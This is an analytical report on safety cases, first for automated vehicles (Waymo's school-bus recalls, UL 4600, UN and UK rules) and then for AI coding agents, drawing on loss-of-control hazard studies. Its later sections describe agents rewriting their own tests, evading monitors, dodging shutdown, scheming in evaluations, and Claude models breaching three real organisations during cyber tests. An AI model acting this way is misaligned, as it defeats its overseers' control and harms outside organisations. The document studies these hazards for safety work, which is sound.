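| Pedestrians | 30 | 25 | −17% |
| Cyclists | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| Total | 100 | 60 | −40% |

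The automated vehicles prevent 40 deaths a year, and a city that banned them to protect cyclists would have more deaths overall. But cyclists bear a higher risk, without having been asked, so that people in cars can have a lower one. Under ALARP, the company would have to look for an affordable way to reduce the 15 cyclist deaths, regardless of the total number of deaths. The careful-driver criterion would probably reject the system's behaviour near cyclists, because it is worse there than even average driving.

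The harm to cyclists is also harder to detect than the benefit. The fall in total deaths from 100 to 60 is obvious in the first year, but chance alone would produce 15 or more cyclist deaths in about 8 percent of years even if the vehicles were no more dangerous to cyclists than human drivers. A regulator who looks only at the total could approve a much larger fleet before there is enough data to tell whether the vehicles are more dangerous to cyclists, so the safety case should contain a separate claim for each group.

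McDermid and colleagues include a process for such questions that extends the safety case to cover benefits, harms, human autonomy, fairness and transparency. The process can influence what the team treats as acceptably safe, but it gives no formula for trading one group's deaths against another's.

### What standards and law require

UL 4600 is the main standard for the safety case of an autonomous product. It lists the subjects a safety case must address but does not set a required accident rate. Ellis and colleagues compare its method to arguing a case in court. ISO has added two narrower documents for road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI components, including their data. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of a whole automated driving system. All three are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

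On 24 June 2026 a UN forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, so binding international rules are close. The rules require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor the vehicles in service. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver and comply with traffic rules. Minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs record that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach suits systems that face too many possible situations to test, but the result then depends heavily on the skill of whoever assesses the safety case.

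The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. Under a 1958 agreement with more than 60 parties, a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to a 1998 agreement, which does not require members to recognize each other's approvals. Members that vote for a rule under the 1998 agreement must consider it through their own procedures but need not adopt it. China is already drafting mandatory national standards based on the text, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). The secretary of the UN working party expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027.

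The UK's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 combines two of the acceptance criteria. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety overall. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, which is relevant to a briefing like Cruise's. The government has been bringing the Act into effect in stages, and in 2025 it aimed to finish in the second half of 2027.

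US federal regulators mostly act after a problem has appeared. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which have so far not required a safety case for driving software. They must report certain crashes and recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. States can add conditions, as California did with Cruise's permits.

Aviation authorities must approve an aircraft before it can fly commercially, so they can demand evidence about a learned component before it enters service. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists or works with people. It covers models trained before release and excludes those that keep learning in flight. EASA began turning this approach into formal rules with a proposal in late 2025. Two industry bodies, SAE and EUROCAE, have been preparing a joint standard.

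The practical differences are in who checks the evidence, and when:

| Source of the requirement | Status | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | An independent assessor, who may work for the same company |
| ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 | Voluntary | Whoever the company or its customer appoints |
| UN rules, 1958 agreement | Binding in countries that apply them, once in force | A national approval authority, before sale |
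| UN rules, 1998 agreement | Binding only if a country adopts them | Depends on the country |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Binding, in stages | The government, before and during use |
| US federal rules | Binding on vehicle standards, crash reports and defects | The manufacturer before sale, NHTSA afterwards |
| EASA guidance on machine learning | Guidance within a binding approval process | The aviation authority, before use |

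### When an update breaks a claim

A safety case describes one version of a system in one set of conditions. Before each change, a team uses a procedure called *change control* to decide which claims the change could affect and what evidence must be renewed. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard change control can be.

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus showing flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how its cars came to break this rule. An older feature kept the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove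 on to clear the way.

Neither the feature nor the new prediction method was obviously dangerous by itself. A test of whether the predictions were more accurate could easily have missed the problem. To find it in advance, an engineer would have had to trace which other functions used the predictions, then repeat the tests for each claim that depended on them. For the school-bus claim, that might have meant replaying several thousand recorded bus encounters with the new software and checking that the car never moved too early.

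Monitoring has to catch what such tests miss. UL 4600 and later research recommend giving a claim a *safety performance indicator*, a measurement that shows in service whether the claim still holds. A suitable indicator here is how many times a car passes a bus with active signals per 1,000 bus encounters. Other claims are harder to monitor. In an example from Schubert and colleagues, engineers want to know how often a car fails to detect pedestrians at a crosswalk, but the car cannot count people it has not detected, so the engineers have to use substitutes such as the model's uncertainty, the weather and the time of day.

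Waymo's monitoring found the bus problem. The company dates the first known event to 22 September 2025. It decided on an urgent software fix 38 days later and had installed it in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, 56 days after the first event. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. In December it declared a recall, which was mainly a formal report to the regulator because it had already replaced the software.

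Waymo could have restricted the service in the meantime. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, asked the company to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, but it would not. Waymo did restrict its service in two later recalls. NHTSA (2026) records that it tightened its weather limits while it worked on a fix for cars that drove into flooded roads, and it restricted freeway driving because of the construction-site problem. Narrowing the operating conditions is often the quickest way to make a safety case valid again, because a company can withdraw a claim in a day but may need months to rebuild the evidence for it.

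#### After the fix

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

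Here the software correctly stopped and asked for help when it was unsure. The failed claim concerned a person's answer, so changing the software's priorities could not fix it. A safety case that relies on remote assistants needs evidence of how often they are wrong, how clearly they can see the scene and what the car does with a mistaken answer. Waymo could, for example, require two people to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, since waiting does little harm.

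There may have been other causes as well. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If the earliest ones happened in May, they came before the release that Waymo blames in its recall report.

Whether this behavior is acceptable again depends on the choice of acceptance criterion. Six vehicles passed the bus in Austin that morning, and Waymo's was the only one that the NTSB identifies as automated. Waymo says that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, and CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief applauding the Austin school district for reducing violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year. That earlier total is weak evidence for Waymo's claim without the number of times human drivers met a school bus. Even if Waymo is right, passing the bus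 fails a criterion based on a careful or law-abiding driver, because either would stay stopped.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to establish whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Correcting the one cause Waymo had identified was therefore not enough to make the claim true. Incidents may still have become less frequent, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix and the regulator's count may cover a longer period afterwards. Outsiders cannot check this, because the total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

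*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools close for the summer and citations cover only recorded violations. NHTSA's inquiry could lead to another recall. The NTSB, which can recommend changes but not order them, opened its own investigation in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months.

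## Applying the methods to software agents

Waymo's engineers knew in advance that their cars would meet school buses and what the law required when they did. It is much harder to foresee what people will ask of a *general-purpose AI agent*, a language model connected to software tools. Such an agent can edit files, run commands and use websites in many steps without a person approving each one. AI companies now let these agents change the companies' own code and infrastructure.

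Regulation is one reason to assess agents formally. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define them, and that California's law on frontier AI also leaves the method largely open. The other reason is that developers mostly test the model by itself. A test of whether a model can write malware does not show whether staff properly check the code it writes or could stop it in time.

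### What has to be redefined

The steps of an assessment stay the same, but most of the terms need new content:

| | Parcel depot | Coding agent inside an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | Vans, building sensors, central computer | The agent, the staff who use and check it, monitoring software, company policies |
| Operating domain | The yard, its speed limit, who may walk there | Permitted tasks, files, commands and networks, and how long the agent may run alone |
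| Control actions | Brake, steer, send a new path | Write code, run a command; for staff, change permissions or stop the agent |
| Loss | Injury, damage | Theft of company secrets, loss of control over the code |
| Fallback | Stop the van | Stop the agent, perhaps halfway through a change |

A list of permitted commands works like an operational design domain in restrictive mode, because it excludes anything not on the list. But it limits which commands the agent runs more than what the agent uses them for. For example, a command that copies a file may be harmless or disastrous, depending on the file and the destination.

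The fallback needs its own hazard analysis, as it did for Cruise's robotaxi. If someone stops an agent after it deletes an old database but before it writes the new one, the data is gone. Programs the agent started may also keep running.

A company that buys an agent has a further problem with the boundary. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) consider a fictional robotics firm that wants an agent to write code for robots that work beside people. The firm's safety case would need evidence about the model inside the agent. Barrett and colleagues find that developers do not currently give customers a safety case for the model.

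### A study of loss of control

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues analysed a coding agent at an imaginary AI company. They based the company on public documents by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, and assumed it already had substantial safeguards, including automated monitoring, human code review and restricted environments for some agents.

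They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They count losing human control over the company's code or infrastructure as one of six losses, though their definition seems to describe a hazard, since harm has yet to follow. The other five are losses of intellectual property, ethical or safety standards, reputation, revenue and legal compliance.

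Carlucci and colleagues used STPA, a method for finding unsafe commands, and two related methods, STECA and FRAM. STECA checks whether a written plan for operating a system gives every task an owner and every controller the feedback it needs. FRAM is used to find ways that ordinary variation in people's work can combine into an accident without any single failure.

They set aside fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP, mainly because these methods start from failures of parts or from well-defined processes. That seems too strict. One of their own loss scenarios is a broken connection between a supervisor and the agent, which an FMEA could easily cover. In the braking-system comparison, FMEA and STPA each caught hazards that the other missed.

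Their STPA began with eight hazards. The examples here are illustrative:

| | Hazard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H-1 | The agent has more permissions than its task needs | An agent that is fixing a web page can read customer records |
| H-2 | The agent's work enters the code without an effective independent check | A reviewer approves 2,000 lines in two minutes |
| H-3 | Only automated software filters critical monitoring data before people see it | A filter discards a genuine warning |
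| H-4 | Safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy | A stronger model arrives, but the old monitor stays |
| H-5 | The agent gets a problem beyond its validated uses | An agent validated on small repairs redesigns the login system |
| H-6 | The agent works faster than people can detect problems and intervene | A harmful change goes live before anyone reads the alert |
| H-7 | The agent influences the criteria, tools or data that people use to evaluate it | The agent rewrites the tests that its code must pass |
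| H-8 | Dependencies prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version | Other services fail when the agent stops |

#### From a hazard to a constraint

The first safety constraint reverses H-4 and requires safeguards to match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. If they fall short, a second constraint requires the company to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. If losses have already occurred, a third constraint requires the company to halt the model, audit what it did, repair the harm and validate the safeguards before restarting it.

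Engineers still have to turn these constraints into testable requirements. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of 100 planted acts of sabotage by the old model, but only 60 of 100 by its replacement. The company could bar the new model from changing shared code until the monitor catches 90 again. Someone would have to justify the figure of 90, and the test covers only the kinds of sabotage its designers thought of. No test can completely establish a model's "actual" capabilities, so the company can never fully verify that it has met the first constraint.

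The next step in STPA is to identify which commands could go wrong. For example, it is an unsafe control action if the safety team stops the agent only after it has produced harmful output. This may happen because the approval procedure is too slow or the warning arrives late. In the monitoring arrangements that Carlucci and colleagues describe, a person sees a flagged case about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. Suppose an agent runs for four hours, issues a command every ten seconds and does something harmful after ten minutes. If the whole run counts as one interaction, a reviewer sees the problem about four hours and 20 minutes after it occurs, and the agent has issued another 1,380 commands by then. Filters that block risky actions immediately could help, but the imaginary company has not evaluated them against its own list of risks.

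The other two methods add reasons why H-4 might arise and persist. With STECA, Carlucci and colleagues found that the public documents name an executive who can allow internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with matching authority to pause or restrict it. The second constraint requires such a person, who may exist without appearing in the documents. With FRAM, they found that the mismatch can appear overnight when the model is replaced, or grow slowly as staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to find anything and review more code in the same time. Together, these changes weaken the safeguards.

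FRAM also highlighted the explanation an agent attaches to its code. A human reviewer who reads it first may check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code on its own. Suppose an AI reviewer and a human reviewer each miss a tenth of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, 1 harmful change in 100 gets past both. If persuasive explanations mislead both reviewers, so that the human misses half of what the AI reviewer missed, 1 in 20 gets past both, even though each reviewer still misses only a tenth overall.

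### What the study leaves untested

The exercise shows that analysts can apply these methods to a software agent with little adaptation, and that they can draw up specific questions for a developer from public documents alone. It does not show that any of the eight hazards exists at a real company. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so their FRAM analysis describes how people are supposed to work, although the method is meant to describe how they actually work. They decline to rank the hazards because they lack the data to estimate likelihood and severity.

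The STPA also has gaps that more data would not fill. Its table covers seven control actions but omits approving code and approving a new model for internal use, the decisions most relevant to H-2 and H-4. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately kept the control structure simple. They also found no unsafe control action for STPA's fourth prompt, a command that stops too soon or lasts too long. One candidate would be the safety team lifting a restriction before it has fixed the monitor.

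A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios, and a second instance grouped them into 35 general types. Carlucci and colleagues warn that this help may have skewed which scenarios they considered. They argue that tests of the model alone would not have produced their findings. This is plausible, since the findings concern people and procedures, but Carlucci and colleagues did not compare them with those of another team or method.

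### Where the transfer is disputed

Jackson and colleagues question how far older risk methods apply to open-ended use. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can usually specify how their systems might fail, but a general-purpose system can fail in ways nobody has listed. Workshop participants therefore thought many current risk estimates are effectively lower bounds. A company can use a lower bound to help compare two safeguards, but not to show that total risk is below a limit.

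There is also no agreement on which hazards to list. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, discuss a definition of catastrophe that starts at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model with a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the expected harm reaches that level. Separating hazards from losses partly resolves this. The wrong goal can be a hazard at any scale, and the threshold then determines which losses the assessment covers, though someone still has to choose it.

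Scarce data on frequency is a harder problem. Engineers can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that concern Jackson and colleagues have not happened. Estimates built from smaller steps have the same difficulty with dependence as a fault tree. A model with *n* uncertain quantities has

*n(n − 1) / 2*

pairs that might be correlated, which is 10 pairs for five quantities and 45 for ten. Most current models assume that there are no correlations, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others.

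Feakins and colleagues point out that if human extinction counts as infinitely severe, any chance of it gives an infinite risk, so a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-billion chance would rank equally. They suggest the British ALARP test, which weighs a safety measure's cost against its benefit, but a developer cannot apply it without some idea of how much the measure reduces the risk.

The most serious objection to these methods is that an agent might work against its safeguards, which a mechanical part does not do. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover a model that deliberately evades monitoring. STPA can include such behaviour, but only if the analysts think of it first. Carlucci and colleagues' loss scenarios cover misleading feedback and an agent that acts quickly to avoid a shutdown.

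Measured rates are also less reliable if the system can respond to the measurement. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the rate of *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. They suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. That would be reasonable if the model behaved the same way in use as in tests, but workshop participants were concerned that models may recognise an evaluation. It is safer to treat the agent as engineers treat a human attacker, by assuming that it will try to evade the safeguards, instructing a test agent to do so, and measuring how often that agent succeeds. A more capable agent may still find a route that the test agent missed.

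### Hazard analysis without a probability

Hazard analysis can still be useful despite these objections. Jackson and colleagues want better numbers, but they also think building a risk model is useful before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes assumptions, missing evidence and the steps a threat depends on. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to transfer poorly, but note that safety engineers already accept qualitative arguments. The agreement between the workshop report and the loss-of-control study is weaker support than it looks, because Fillingham and another researcher, Jakub Kryś, worked on both.

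An incident from the summer of 2026 shows how much can depend on one unchecked assumption. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security exercises that were supposed to take place in isolated environments. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), the models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left them with access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that neither it nor Irregular knew.

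The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic suspended its cyber evaluations the same day and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

An analyst could have found this weakness without estimating a probability, by asking what feedback would show that the test machines had a route to the internet when they must have none. An automated check could have tried to reach a harmless outside address before each batch of tests and cancelled the batch if the connection succeeded. Telling the models that they were offline added no protection, because it repeated the same false assumption. That assumption does not explain everything, since in one of the incidents, according to Help Net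 Security, a model continued after concluding that it was probably dealing with a real system.

A frequency would have been misleading. Anthropic found about one incident per 47,000 runs in its review of 141,006 test runs, but the incidents shared a cause. The rate could be far lower in a properly isolated environment, or far higher with a more capable model and the same open connection.

The incidents fit H-1 on Carlucci and colleagues' list, since the models had network access that their task did not require. But the study draws the system boundary around the developer, and the faulty environment involved an outside partner. None of the study's six losses covers harm to another organisation, so an analyst who reused them unchanged would have recorded the break-ins only through their effects on Anthropic, such as damage to its reputation or legal standing. A safety case limited to released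 products would also have missed the break-ins, because they happened during testing and one of the three models was for internal research. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that existing safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on the decision to deploy and neglect the rest of a system's life.
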